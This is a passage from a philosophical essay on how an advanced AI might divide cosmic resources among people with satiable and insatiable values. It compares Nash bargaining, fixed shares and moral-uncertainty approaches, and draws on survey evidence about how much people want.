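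Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the region humanity could affect was more than a billion times as large as earlier estimates implied. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it absurd that such a discovery should make unbounded views almost irrelevant to choices whose effects have not changed. For example, someone who is unsure whether value is bounded might face a decision about a single galaxy. If she thinks that 20 galaxies are within reach, then on the unbounded view this one is worth 1/20 of the best future. When she learns that there are 20 billion, its share falls to one 20-billionth. On the bounded view, the galaxy may be worth just as much as before, so the unbounded view's influence on her decision falls by a factor of a billion.

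There are other ways to set the scale, and much depends on the choice. For example, a decision-maker might divide her confidence equally among three views. Value is unbounded in both directions on the first, bounded in both directions on the second, and bounded above but not below on the third. All three are scaled so that extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. A common-sense utopia is then worth only 0.0001 on the first view, but 0.8 on the other two. The worst feasible future is −1 on the first two views and −10,000 on the third.

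She can choose a safe option, with a 90 percent chance of a common-sense utopia and 5 percent each for the best future and extinction. Or she can choose an ambitious option, with a 70 percent chance of the best future, 20 percent of extinction and 10 percent of the worst future. The table gives the average value of each option under three ways of comparing value across the views.

| What the views agree on | Safe option | Ambitious option |
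|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap between extinction and the worst future | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| The value of comparable outcomes, pair by pair | 167 | 1,667 |

On the first scale, the ambitious option is far worse than extinction. The pair-by-pair method in the last row is based on the idea that the unbounded view and the view with no lower bound should agree about how bad the worst future is, because both count suffering in proportion to its amount. To make them agree, she multiplies the unbounded view's figures by 10,000. The best future is then worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on the others, and the ambitious option is ten times as good as the safe one.

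MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss equalising the variance of the views, so that each has the same typical spread of values over a fixed range of possible outcomes. In their calculation, this makes the safe option slightly more attractive than the other. They avoid firm conclusions but think that, on the most plausible methods, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger for the unbounded view than for the bounded ones. If they are right, total utilitarianism deserves more influence than an equal scale gives it.

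In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Harry Lloyd doubts that any such comparison makes sense. He considers an amplified version of a moral theory, in which everything matters a hundred times as much. It ranks all options and gambles exactly as the original does, yet maximising expected choiceworthiness would give it far more influence over what to do. Lloyd thinks the strength of moral reasons can be compared only within a theory. For instance, someone who comes to believe that animals have rights may conclude that killing an animal is nearly as bad as killing a human. This compares two acts under one theory, so it doesn't require a scale that covers both her old view and her new one.

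### What a larger universe does to a bargain

The larger-universe example is about one person weighing moral views, and it only partly applies to bargaining. If the family-minded person wants one galaxy, she gets it under the Nash rule whether there are 20 galaxies or 20 billion. The total utilitarian gets 19 in the first case and 19,999,999,999 in the second, so he loses nothing if the universe turns out to be larger.

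The result changes for a party whose returns keep diminishing but never reach zero. Let its utility from n galaxies be log(1 + n). With 20 galaxies to divide, the Nash rule gives it about 6.1. With 20 billion, it gets 920 million, as in the earlier comparison of utility curves. Its share falls from 30 percent to 4.6 percent, but it now receives hundreds of millions of galaxies that each add very little to its utility.

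The total utilitarian could argue that the smaller deal had already set a fair exchange rate. When the logarithmic party had 6.1 galaxies, one more would have raised its utility by about 1/7.1, and under the Nash rule that gain just offset the utilitarian's loss of a galaxy. If the AI kept this rate when the universe turned out to be larger, it would again give the logarithmic party 6.1 galaxies and the utilitarian everything else. Instead, the Nash rule sets a new rate, under which a gain about 130 million times smaller justifies taking a galaxy from the utilitarian.

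However, if the old rate were kept, the logarithmic party would gain nothing from a universe a billion times as large, although it would like more galaxies. Under the new Nash deal, the logarithmic party's utility rises about tenfold, while the linear party's holdings grow from 14 galaxies to 19 billion. Most people would probably expect both parties to benefit from such a discovery. MacAskill and Moorhouse's example is therefore more persuasive against a method for weighing moral theories than against a rule for dividing resources between people. The same complaint applies to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, since it measures every gain as a fraction of the most a party could get.

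### Bargaining over one decision or all of them

The Nash rule does not compare how much an outcome matters to different parties, but it can reflect which decisions matter most to each party. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Jenny, who has equal confidence in total utilitarianism and in a common-sense moral view. She has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people.

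The total utilitarian view slightly favours killing one person over letting two die, and strongly favours spending the money on extinction risk. The common-sense view strongly opposes killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. The table shows the value of each combination, with the total utilitarian figure first.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
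| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, under the Nash rule she tosses one coin to decide about the killing and another to decide about the money. All four combinations are equally likely, so the expected value is 0 on both views. If she bargains over both choices together, she follows each view on the choice with the higher stakes according to that view, so she lets two people die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk. This combination has a value of 9 on each view. With a disagreement value of −10 for both, its Nash product is 19 × 19 = 361, compared with 10 × 10 = 100 for the coin tosses.

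The total utilitarian can get far more from a single bargain over everything than from many separate ones. If an AI held a separate bargain between him and the family-minded person for each of 20 billion galaxies, ignoring the others each time, both would rather have the galaxy in question than nothing. Under the Nash rule, a coin toss would decide each one, and he would end up with about half. In a single bargain, she needs just one galaxy and he gets the rest, which gives him nearly 10 billion more galaxies, or about 5 × 10⁵⁷ more minds.

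Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this dependence against the Nash model. No person can consider all her choices at once, so she must divide them into manageable parts, and any way of dividing them looks arbitrary. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem as long as every moral view treats the choices as separate matters. In their 2019 paper, they tentatively conclude that the bargaining model is inferior to at least one version of that theory, and they name the bargaining model's resistance to fanaticism as the best reason to disagree. In the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, they call it an open question which is better.

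An advanced AI could consider many more decisions together than Jenny can, which would weaken the objection, but it would still have to decide how many to include. The total utilitarian benefits when the bargain grows from one galaxy to all of them, but may lose if it also covers universes that might have existed instead of this one.

### Tom and Eve

The computer engineer Wei Dai described this danger in 2014. People once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, but the best current guess is that it will support only a finite amount, on the order of 10¹²⁰ operations. Dai imagines two people who, some years ago, gave a probability of one half to this figure and one half to at least 3↑↑↑3 operations. The second number is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion levels.

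Tom is a total utilitarian who owns $1 million. Eve is an egoist who cares mainly about her own near future. They agree that if the universe is small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, and if it is vast, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Eve's expected gain is

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $100,000 = $450,000

Tom expects to lose the same amount of money, but he cares about what the money can do. He would use it to make it more likely that advanced technology leads to a good future. If a dollar does R times as much good in the vast universe as in the small one, his expected gain, measured in the good that a dollar does in the small universe, is

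½ × 100,000 × R − ½ × 1,000,000

This is positive whenever R is above 10. Since the vast universe could hold far more than ten times as many lives, Tom gladly accepts. Then they learn that the universe is small, and Tom has to hand over everything.

Dai applied the same reasoning to the moral parliament. Delegates who care about filling the universe with happy lives would have traded their votes in small universes for votes in vast ones. Since our universe appears to be small, other delegates should now control the parliament. Dai still cared about the lives our universe could hold, and asked whether it would be right to stop because of a deal imaginary delegates would have made. Cosmology is still uncertain, so delegates today would have reason to make more such deals.

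The Nash rule can produce the same result. Let two universes be equally likely, one a million times as large as the other. A hungry party values resources in proportion to their amount. A second party cares only about what fraction it controls of whichever universe turns out to be real. If the second party gets a fraction a of the small universe and b of the large one, its expected utility is (a + b)/2. The hungry party's expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

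((1 − a) + 1,000,000 × (1 − b)) / 1,000,001

The Nash product is largest at a = 1 and b = 0, where the second party gets the whole small universe and none of the large one. The product is then almost 0.5, compared with 0.25 if the parties split both universes evenly. If the small universe turns out to be real, the hungry party gets nothing.

The family-minded person is much less of a threat to the total utilitarian. Suppose she needs 1 percent of the small universe, the same amount as a hundred-millionth of the large one. The Nash rule gives her what she needs in both. He keeps the other 99 percent of the small universe because she has no use for it and would give him nothing in return. The greater threat to him comes from parties who could use everything he has to trade, as Eve could use all of Tom's money. This threat is probably greater in decisions about money and effort before the AI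 exists than in the division of distant galaxies, because nearly everyone has some use for money.

### Which deals still bind

The simplest reply is that Dai's delegates are imaginary, so nobody made their trades. But nobody made the hypothetical bargain that the AI is supposed to carry out either, so this reply also counts against that bargain. If the AI should respect a division that people would have agreed to, its designers need a reason to ignore trades that those people would also have agreed to.

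They could forbid such trades, but Dai pointed out that the parliament could then choose one option when every delegate considers another at least as good. Avoiding such choices is one of the main attractions of bargaining.

In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lloyd accepts that Dai's worry is a good one and offers a more careful answer. His approach gives each moral theory a portion of a person's resources in proportion to her confidence in it, and imagined agents for the theories can then trade. He proposes that she should follow the contracts these agents would have signed if they had known then what she knows now, rather than feel bound by those they would have signed on her old evidence. Otherwise, he says, the "dead hand" of her past evidence would control her.

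Lloyd gives the example of a person who has 100 units of a resource to spend now and a 20 percent chance of receiving another 100 later. She has equal confidence in two theories, and an agent bargains on behalf of each. By the first theory's standards, spending the later units on the wrong purpose would be a large loss, so its agent concedes on the present spending in exchange for control over most of the later units. Under the contract the agents sign in advance, about 75 of the later 100 units go to the purpose the first theory prefers. If the agents had known for certain that the extra units would arrive, the second theory's agent would have demanded better terms, and only about 55 would have gone to that purpose. Lloyd thinks that if the units do arrive, the person should spend about 55 of them on that purpose.

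The same rule releases Tom from the contract, because he would have had nothing to gain from promising Eve $1 million if he had known that the universe was small. Eve likewise wouldn't have promised him $100,000 if she had known that it was vast, so no money changes hands in either case.

But this also removes the benefit of the deal. Both Tom and Eve expected to gain from it, and both would have been sorry to hear in advance that nobody would enforce it. A homeowner whose house never burns down can't reclaim her insurance premiums by arguing that she wouldn't have bought insurance if she had known. If she could, no one would sell it. Lloyd's agents sign their contracts believing that others will enforce them strictly, but the person they represent will replace those contracts as soon as her evidence changes.

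His rule is easier to defend for one person than for a group. When Jenny revises her beliefs about the universe, she wrongs nobody by dropping a bargain between two of her own theories. Eve is a separate person, and if she had taken the risk of paying Tom, she would have a claim to her winnings. A hypothetical bargain over AI falls between these cases, because the parties are separate people but none of them has promised or risked anything.

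The designers therefore have to decide what the imagined negotiators know. If they know how large the reachable universe is, the total utilitarian has no possible vast universe in which to gain influence, so he keeps his influence in ours. If they bargain before knowing, he may trade away his influence in our universe for more influence in a vast one. By his own standards, he could hardly call that result unfair, since he would have insisted on the trade. Without such a trade, people with unbounded views could claim more influence in our universe because more is at stake for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge the argument from this trade as one way to resist their own conclusion that unbounded views should carry more weight.

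### Influence over larger universes

Dai's later essay *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) allows that a total utilitarian may have various reasons to reject the argument from imaginary trades. They might instead look for ways to affect universes much larger than ours. For example, our universe could be a computer simulation running inside a far richer one. A future superintelligence might escape by exploiting a flaw in the computer, or the simulators might let it out from altruism or because they wanted company.

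Dai suggests using some of our universe's resources to find out whether anything like this is possible. This would mostly take philosophical reasoning that no experiment could check, and a mistake could waste more value than our universe contains, so Dai wants future AI systems to be good at philosophy as well as aligned with human values. Dai leaves open whether the idea is a form of "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger gets money from someone by promising an enormous reward that is unlikely to arrive.

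The total utilitarian might become less resource-hungry if he took up this search. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a civilisation trying to produce infinite value, or to trade with whoever might be simulating it, would try the most promising approaches first, so each further galaxy would add less to its chance of success. His utility would then rise steeply at first and flatten out, so the Nash rule would give him a smaller share against a linear opponent. They are not sure that returns would diminish, because someone who found a way to create infinite value might still want to create as much of it as possible.

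## The view that shares should not depend on how much a party wants

Someone could reject both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky divisions because they depend at all on how much each party wants. On this view, each party owns a fixed share of the resources before bargaining begins, and may then use it, keep it or trade it. The family-minded person and the total utilitarian would each start with half of everything. The family-minded person needs only 1 percent, so she could offer the utilitarian her other 49 percent.

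### Expensive tastes

Political philosophers have long argued about whether people who want more should get more. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, imagined a wealthy man writing his will. One of his children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, and another is a poet who needs very little. The father will leave them different amounts if he wants them to be equally well off, but he may leave them all the same amount if he wants them to have equal resources. Most people think the blind child has a claim to more, but few think the playboy does, even though he needs more money than someone with cheaper tastes to be equally content.

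Dworkin concluded that equality should be about resources. In one of his arguments, Jack and Jill have equal resources and enjoy their lives about equally. Jack believes that with unlimited resources he could discover how the universe began, so he thinks his present life is only a small fraction as good as it could be. Jill has no such dream and thinks her life is fairly close to its best. Dworkin saw no reason to take anything from Jill for Jack's sake. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would favour Jack, because it is designed to give everyone the same fraction of their ideal. For the same reason, it gave people who wanted one star only an 80-millionth of a star in the population of 8 billion.

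Jack may still regret that he doesn't have more. Dworkin thought that only reasonable regrets should count, and that nobody can reasonably regret not having an unfairly large share. So we need to know what a fair share is before we can use people's regrets to judge a division. If Dworkin is right, the total utilitarian can't show that his share is unfair just by pointing out how far it falls short of his ideal.

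Dworkin's own account of fair shares starts with an imagined auction on a desert island. *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* explains that bidders with equal means divide the island's resources until nobody prefers anyone else's bundle. This condition is called the envy test.

The Nash division of 1 and 99 percent passes the envy test. The family-minded person would gain nothing by swapping shares with the total utilitarian, who would lose a great deal. Any division that gives the family-minded person between 1 and 50 percent also passes. But a party with the utility function log(1 + x/0.01), which gets 23 percent under the Nash rule, would much rather have its opponent's 77 percent. Between that party and a hungry opponent, only an equal split passes. The Nash rule therefore fails the envy test exactly when the more modest party could use a larger share.

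With equal starting shares, someone who uses little of their share also has more left over than someone who uses a lot. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) notes that Dworkin would allow inequalities that arise because some people choose "to consume less expensively rather than more". Under the Nash rule, however, a party that wants little usually ends up with less.

### Tastes that people did not choose

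Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, agreed with Dworkin about some expensive tastes but not others. In one example, Louis has trained himself to need old claret and plovers' eggs. Neither philosopher would give him extra money for them, in Cohen's case because Louis chose to develop the taste. In another, Paul loves photography, which he can't afford, while Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Dworkin's theory gives Paul no claim to help, because he could afford to fish as easily as Fred does. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography, because Paul hates fishing and can't help it.

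A total utilitarian who reluctantly found an argument convincing may be more like Paul than Louis. If each party gets half of all resources, he is 50 percent satisfied, while the family-minded person is 100 percent satisfied. If he can't help having these values, Cohen's reasoning suggests that he should get more than half.

Cohen's example of Jude also suggests that the easily satisfied party could accept less. Jude needs less money than other people to be equally happy, even after reading Hemingway and developing a taste for bullfights. Cohen would give him enough to travel to Spain, but thinks it reasonable to give him somewhat less than others because he gets so much happiness from so little money. Cohen has no formula for the deduction, so it is unclear where between 50 and 99 percent the total utilitarian's share should fall.

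According to *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (Knight 2009), Cohen later became more sympathetic to chosen expensive tastes when they rest on a judgement about what is valuable. Total utilitarianism rests on such a judgement, but the total utilitarian doesn't want galaxies for his own enjoyment. Dworkin argued that even people who want to equalise welfare should ignore wishes about how others fare and about impersonal causes. On that view, the total utilitarian has no claim to extra resources for the people he would like to create.

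### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick criticised utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", which gets far more utility from resources than anyone else does. If an apple gives an ordinary person 1 unit of utility and the monster 100, giving the monster all of ten apples yields 1,000 units, while an equal split yields 505. A rule that maximises total utility would therefore leave the ordinary person with nothing.

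The Nash rule ignores the scale of each party's utilities, so this kind of monster can't get more apples just by having larger utilities. But the rule still gives the monster most of the apples if the ordinary person wants only one.

| Rule | Apples for the person and the monster, if both always want more | Apples for each, if the person wants only one |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of utilities | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
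| Nash | 5 and 5 | 1 and 9 |
| Fixed equal shares, before any trade | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

Someone who favours fixed shares thinks the monster should get no extra apples for enjoying them more or for never having enough. If the ordinary person has four apples she doesn't want, she gets to decide what happens to them.

### Fixed shares for moral theories

Lloyd applies the same idea to one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. He imagines an investment banker who plans to donate most of her earnings. She has 60 percent confidence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40 percent in one that favours protecting future generations from climate change. Lloyd thinks she should split her donations 60/40.

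Maximising expected choiceworthiness rarely gives that answer. Suppose each theory holds that its preferred charities do five times as much good per dollar as the others. If h percent of the money goes to global health, the expected choiceworthiness is

0.6 × (5h + 100 − h) + 0.4 × (h + 5(100 − h)) = 260 + 0.8h

which is highest when global health gets everything.

The weighted Nash rule gives a 60/40 split if both theories value donations linearly. But if the global health theory has a square-root utility function, its share falls to 43 percent when neither theory gets anything without a deal. If the alternative to a deal is a 60/40 lottery for the whole budget, its share is about 50 percent. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should affect how much money it gets.

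Each theory has an imaginary agent who owns that theory's share of the money. These agents can trade promises as well as resources. Lloyd compares this to a deal with someone who knows embarrassing facts about you and would like to gossip. If you value his silence more than he values gossiping, you can pay him to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, describes a similar process in which different parts of oneself bargain with each other. He illustrates it with two friends choosing a restaurant. One will only eat at vegan restaurants, while the other would prefer meat but doesn't mind much. They will probably choose a vegan one, but the second friend might ask to pick the bar next time, so giving way on something she cares little about can get her something she cares about more.

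*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) combines fixed shares with the Nash rule, which it uses only to divide the gains from trade. For example, Jane is equally confident in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people even if they would be happy. The utilitarian agent wants to fund fertility treatment, and the anti-natalist agent wants to fund contraception. If each spends half of Jane's money, their efforts cancel out.

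Both agents also see some value in bed nets that protect children from malaria. Suppose spending all the money on either agent's favourite cause is worth 10 to that agent and −10 to the other, while spending it all on nets is worth 3 to both. Splitting the money evenly between fertility and contraception is worth 0 to each, so they agree to spend everything on nets.

### Choices that cannot be split

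Splitting resources can be disastrous in Jackson cases, named after the philosopher Frank Jackson, where the right choice is an option that the decision-maker knows is not the best, because every other option would be reckless. In the usual example, 100 miners are trapped together in one of two shafts. A rescuer can block either shaft against a flood, but she doesn't know which one the miners are in. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, blocking the wrong one kills everyone, and blocking neither kills ten. She should block neither, even though she knows that blocking one of the shafts would save more people.

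Kaczmarek and colleagues adapt the example to moral uncertainty. Ten giraffes are in one shaft and 20 canaries are in the other. The rescuer is equally confident in two views, one on which all the animals' lives have equal value and one on which a canary's life has a quarter of the value of a giraffe's. The table shows the value, on each view, of the animals that would survive.

| Choice | All lives count equally | A canary counts a quarter |
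|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Giving each view half the bricks would kill all the animals. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead use a lottery that gives each view's agent an equal chance of deciding what to do. Without an agreement, the agents expect 15 and 7.5 from the lottery. Blocking neither shaft gives them 16 and 8, so they agree to block neither, whoever wins.

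Sometimes no such agreement is possible. The paper leaves open whether the decision-maker should then follow the lottery or choose the option most likely to win it. One of its authors finds it plausible to let a lottery decide whether to kill one person to save two, while another finds the idea very unattractive.

### Small shares and fanaticism

Kaczmarek and colleagues also present their approach as a way to avoid the problem of fanaticism. They imagine a donor who has almost no faith in a religion that values saving a soul astronomically more than saving a life. The religion's agent controls only a tiny share of her money and can't increase that share by claiming that souls are even more valuable.

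This protection can fail when one party cares a lot about what another does with its share. Suppose one party controls 99 percent of the resources and values each percent it controls at 1. Another party controls the remaining 1 percent and wants to spend it on a project that it values at 1 and the larger party values at −200. A harmless alternative would give the smaller party half as much value per percent.

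Without a deal, the larger view has a utility of 99 − 200 = −101 and the smaller view has 1. In a deal, the smaller view gives up its project and gets y percent of all resources for the harmless alternative. Their gains are

(100 − y) − (−101) = 201 − y

for the larger view and y/2 − 1 for the smaller one. The product of the gains rises until y reaches 101.5, which is more than everything available. The Nash rule therefore gives all the resources to the view that started with 1 percent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model had a similar problem when the more credible view had far more to lose without a deal.

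If the Nash rule also weighted the gains by 99 and 1 percent, the smaller view would get only about 4 percent. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted rule and say the difference doesn't matter for their purposes. It matters a great deal in a case like this, so fixed shares alone do not rule out fanatical results.

### What the surplus could buy

If the family-minded person gave her spare 49 percent to the total utilitarian, the utilitarian's utility would rise from 0.5 to 0.99. What she should ask for in return depends on what she still lacks.

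She might want to be safe. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that something he builds will destroy her community, and she can't reduce that risk with her own resources. Her utility is then 0.9. He can make his technology safer, but each percentage point of risk he removes uses up 1 percent of all resources, which comes out of his share.

If she gives him her surplus and he spends g percent of all resources on safety, she gains g hundredths of utility and he gains 49 − g. The Nash product is proportional to

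g × (49 − g)

It rises until g is 24.5, but a g of 10 is enough to remove the risk completely. She gets full protection, and he gets 89 percent of all resources.

If neither party had owned anything without a deal, the Nash rule would instead maximise

(0.9 + g/100) × (0.99 − g/100)

which peaks at g = 4.5. She would still get her 1 percent but would face a 5.5 percent chance of losing it. Owning half of everything therefore makes her safer, even though she has no use for most of it.

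The rule used to choose a deal also matters. In his earlier paper, Lloyd avoids the Nash rule because some moral theories don't have the kind of utility function it requires. His alternative, Position Maximin, compares only efficient deals that leave nobody worse off than they would be without a deal. For each party, it scores a deal by the fraction of these deals that the party likes no better than that one. It then chooses the deal for which the lower of the two parties' scores is highest.

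In the safety example, the eligible deals run from g = 0, which the total utilitarian likes best, to g = 10, which she likes best. Lloyd's rule picks g = 5, which leaves her facing a 5 percent risk. He gains 44 percent of all resources and could remove that risk by giving up little of his gain, but this doesn't affect the result because the rule uses only each party's ranking of the deals.

She could also ask him to limit what he does with his resources, for example by promising to leave the galaxies nearest hers empty. As with the nondisclosure agreement in Lloyd's example, she would be compensating him for not doing something.

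Or she might want to help other people. She would then have a use for the other 49 percent, so she wouldn't be strictly satiable, but she might still gain by trading. Suppose he can provide twice as much help as she can with the same resources. If she spends the 49 percent herself, other people get 49 units of help. If he takes it and spends h percent of all resources on them, they get 2h units and he keeps 49 − h percent. She gains if h is above 24.5, and he gains if it is below 49.

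The Nash rule maximises (2h − 49) × (49 − h), which gives h = 36.75. Lloyd's rule, which takes the midpoint, gives the same result. Other people get 73.5 units of help instead of 49, and the total utilitarian gets 62.25 percent of all resources for his own purposes.

Such trades require a single bargain that covers safety, aid and galaxies. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that a bargain should include whatever plans the decision-maker can decide on at the time, which for an advanced AI might cover all three.

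### When the seller wants nothing

If the family-minded person is already safe and has no other wishes, her surplus has no definite price. The total utilitarian would pay almost as much as it is worth to him, and she would be willing to give it up for nothing. She has no reason to push for a higher price, because no payment would make her better off. Competition from other buyers wouldn't settle the price either, because they could only offer her things she doesn't want.

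The Nash product doesn't determine what happens to the surplus either. Her gain is zero whether she sells it, gives it away or leaves it unused, so the product is zero in every case.

One of the axioms behind the Nash rule requires the outcome to be efficient, so she would have to give him the 49 percent with nothing in return. That again leaves her with 1 percent and him with 99 percent. If the satiable party wants nothing beyond her 1 percent, fixed shares combined with this requirement therefore lead to the same result as the Nash rule alone.

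Kaczmarek and colleagues treat a similar case differently. George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car and wonders whether to donate the money to protect children from malaria. He mostly believes a common-sense theory that permits either choice, but he has some sympathy for Peter Singer's view that he ought to donate. The agent representing the common-sense theory is indifferent between the two choices, and Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that George may either spend that agent's share on the car or donate it. If the bargain had to be efficient, he would have to donate everything, however little confidence he had in Singer's view.

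This freedom is appealing when the choice is about a car, but in the standard case it would allow the family-minded person to leave 9.8 billion galaxies unused. The total utilitarian would find this much worse than any outcome she would get under the Nash rule.

The AI could transfer any unused resources to whoever wants them. But if the total utilitarian knew he would get the galaxies anyway, he would have no reason to give up anything for her safety. To preserve her bargaining position, the AI would have to work out what she wants in return before releasing the surplus.

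It would also have to specify who gets the surplus. Suppose the 8 billion people in the earlier example each start with 2.5 galaxies. The 7.92 billion satiable people then own 19.8 billion galaxies and need only one star each. If they spread their surplus evenly among the 80 million hungry people, each hungry person ends up with about 250 galaxies, as under the Nash rule. But they could also give it all to one person, and equal starting shares provide no reason to object.

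### Justifying the starting shares

Fixed shares protect people who have never had much and so want little, and nobody can get a larger starting share by exaggerating how much they want. People still have a reason to lie when they trade. For example, the family-minded person could pretend to have plans for her 49 percent to get a better price.

It is harder to explain why anyone should start with a particular share. When one person is torn between moral theories, it is natural to give each theory a share that matches her confidence in it, but shares for separate people need a different basis. Equal shares seem reasonable if nobody created the resources, as with Dworkin's island and the galaxies.

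But equal shares can be unfair to people with greater needs. Arneson (1989) describes Smith and Jones, who have similar tastes and abilities except that Smith has a severe physical disability. If they get equal resources, Smith must spend most of his share on crutches, while Jones can spend his on his goals. Giving Smith more would be fairer, but someone would have to decide which wants count as needs, and fixed shares were supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

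The result also depends on whether equal shares go to people or to sets of values. If a million total utilitarians bargain with one family-minded person, she gets half of everything if each set of values gets an equal share, but less than a millionth if each person does. Equal shares per person would also reward groups for increasing their numbers. If one group created 8 billion new minds with a claim to equal shares, everyone else's starting share would fall from 2.5 galaxies to 1.25.

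Total utilitarians may reject both ways of dividing the resources. They value the galaxies for the people who could live there, but those people get no share because they do not exist yet.

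## Do people's and AI systems' values really stop wanting more?

The family-minded person is imaginary, but all four views on how much she should get assume that some real people or AI systems resemble her, in that a small share of resources would give them almost everything they want.

Whether a party would always accept more resources is a different question from how much it would give up to get them. Suppose a party holds 1 percent of all resources and can gamble it for a chance of having everything. The table shows the largest risk the party would accept of ending up with nothing.

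| Utility from share x | Would it take more for free? | Largest acceptable risk of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| x/0.01, stopping at 1 | Indifferent | 0% |
| The same, plus 0.001x | Yes | 0.1% |
| The same, plus 0.1x | Yes | 9% |
| x/(x + 0.01) | Yes | 49.5% |
| log(1 + x/0.01) | Yes | 85% |
| x | Yes | 99% |

All but the first party would take free resources without limit, yet the second would risk hardly anything for them and the last would risk almost everything. The second and third parties have a weak linear want, a small, never satisfied desire for more that remains after their main wants are met. (Against a hungry opponent, wants as weak as these earn a party nothing beyond its 1 percent under the Nash rule.)

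### How much money people want

Economists commonly assume that human wants are unlimited. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) tested this by asking 7,860 people on six continents to imagine their absolutely ideal life and say how much money they would want in it. The options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the top amount would have made someone the richest person in the world at the time, as the researchers explain in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, an article for the research centre CUSP.

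Fewer than a quarter of the participants chose $100 billion. In 86 percent of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough, and in some countries most were content with $1 million or less. As Quartz reports, $1 million is only $25,000 a year for a 38-year-old who lives to 78.

The money was hypothetical and people gave up nothing by choosing a larger sum, so the survey is mostly evidence about whether people would always accept more. Many apparently wouldn't, at least for themselves. But some may have chosen a modest sum to avoid seeming greedy, or because they thought a vast fortune would bring trouble.

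When the study came out, some economists replied that it had overlooked evidence of insatiable wants. They pointed to papers by Richard Easterlin and colleagues, which used data from a large American study that ran from 1975 to 1991. If people's wants grow with their possessions, someone who says today that $10 million would be enough might no longer say so after living with it for a few years.

Depending on the country, 8 to 39 percent of people wanted as much money as they could get. These people tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. A country's level of economic development made no difference.

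The size of this minority matters in the bargain among 8 billion people. The Nash rule gave each hungry person 250 galaxies because only 1 percent were hungry. If 8 percent are hungry, each gets about 31, and if 39 percent are, each gets about 6. However, someone who wants unlimited money isn't necessarily hungry in the standard sense. A person with a logarithmic utility function would also choose the largest sum on offer, though each extra billion would matter less to her than the last.

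### From ten million dollars to a galaxy

The survey's largest option was 10 million times its smallest, while the resources within reach are about 10²² times those of one star. Even perfect answers to the question about money would cover only a small part of the range that matters in a bargain over galaxies, and that part lies far below a single star.

Money can also buy only what is for sale. No sum available today buys another thousand years of healthy life, so being content with $10 million doesn't show how many extra years a person would want if she could have them.

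Finally, the survey question was about people's own ideal lives. A total utilitarian could truthfully answer that $1 million would be enough for him, and be counted among those with limited wants, while still wanting every galaxy for other people. Someone else might ask for $100 billion to cure a disease and have no use for money once the disease is gone.

The behaviour of very rich people is some evidence of what happens once ordinary wants are met. Forethought describes a common argument that wealth should make people more altruistic. On this argument, the returns from spending on oneself diminish rapidly, while those from helping others diminish more slowly, so even a weak desire to do good should eventually determine how a rich person spends most of their money.

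For example, suppose a person's utility is the logarithm of the dollars she spends on herself plus one ten-millionth of the dollars she gives away. If she already spends c dollars on herself, spending one more adds about 1/c to her utility, which is more than giving it away would add until c reaches 10 million. She therefore keeps the first $10 million and gives away the rest. With $5 million she gives nothing, and with $1 billion she gives 99 percent.

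Forethought estimates that actual billionaires give away about 6 percent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 percent return. It also finds very little correlation today between people's wealth and the proportion they give, and within rich countries, richer people may even give a smaller proportion. Either many rich people lack even a weak desire to do good, or they keep wanting more wealth for longer than logarithmic utility implies.

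We can't tell which from the figure, because it leaves out what happens to the other 94 percent. An owner might reinvest it because she always wants more, because selling shares would mean losing control of her company, or because she plans to leave everything to charity when she dies.

### Paying to save birds

If concern for others also levels off, even altruistic values might need few resources. The best-known evidence that it does comes from Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. They surveyed shoppers in two malls about migratory waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil, asking how much each shopper's household would pay to protect the birds by covering the ponds with wire nets. The questionnaires differed only in the number of birds the nets would save.

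| Birds saved | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

These figures come from 855 usable answers, and the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. The average payment works out to 4 cents per bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third, a pattern psychologists call scope neglect.

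Exxon paid for the research after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, when it expected officials to use a similar survey to estimate the damage. One of the researchers later wrote that the company had not influenced which questions they studied, but a finding that such surveys are unreliable was in Exxon's interest.

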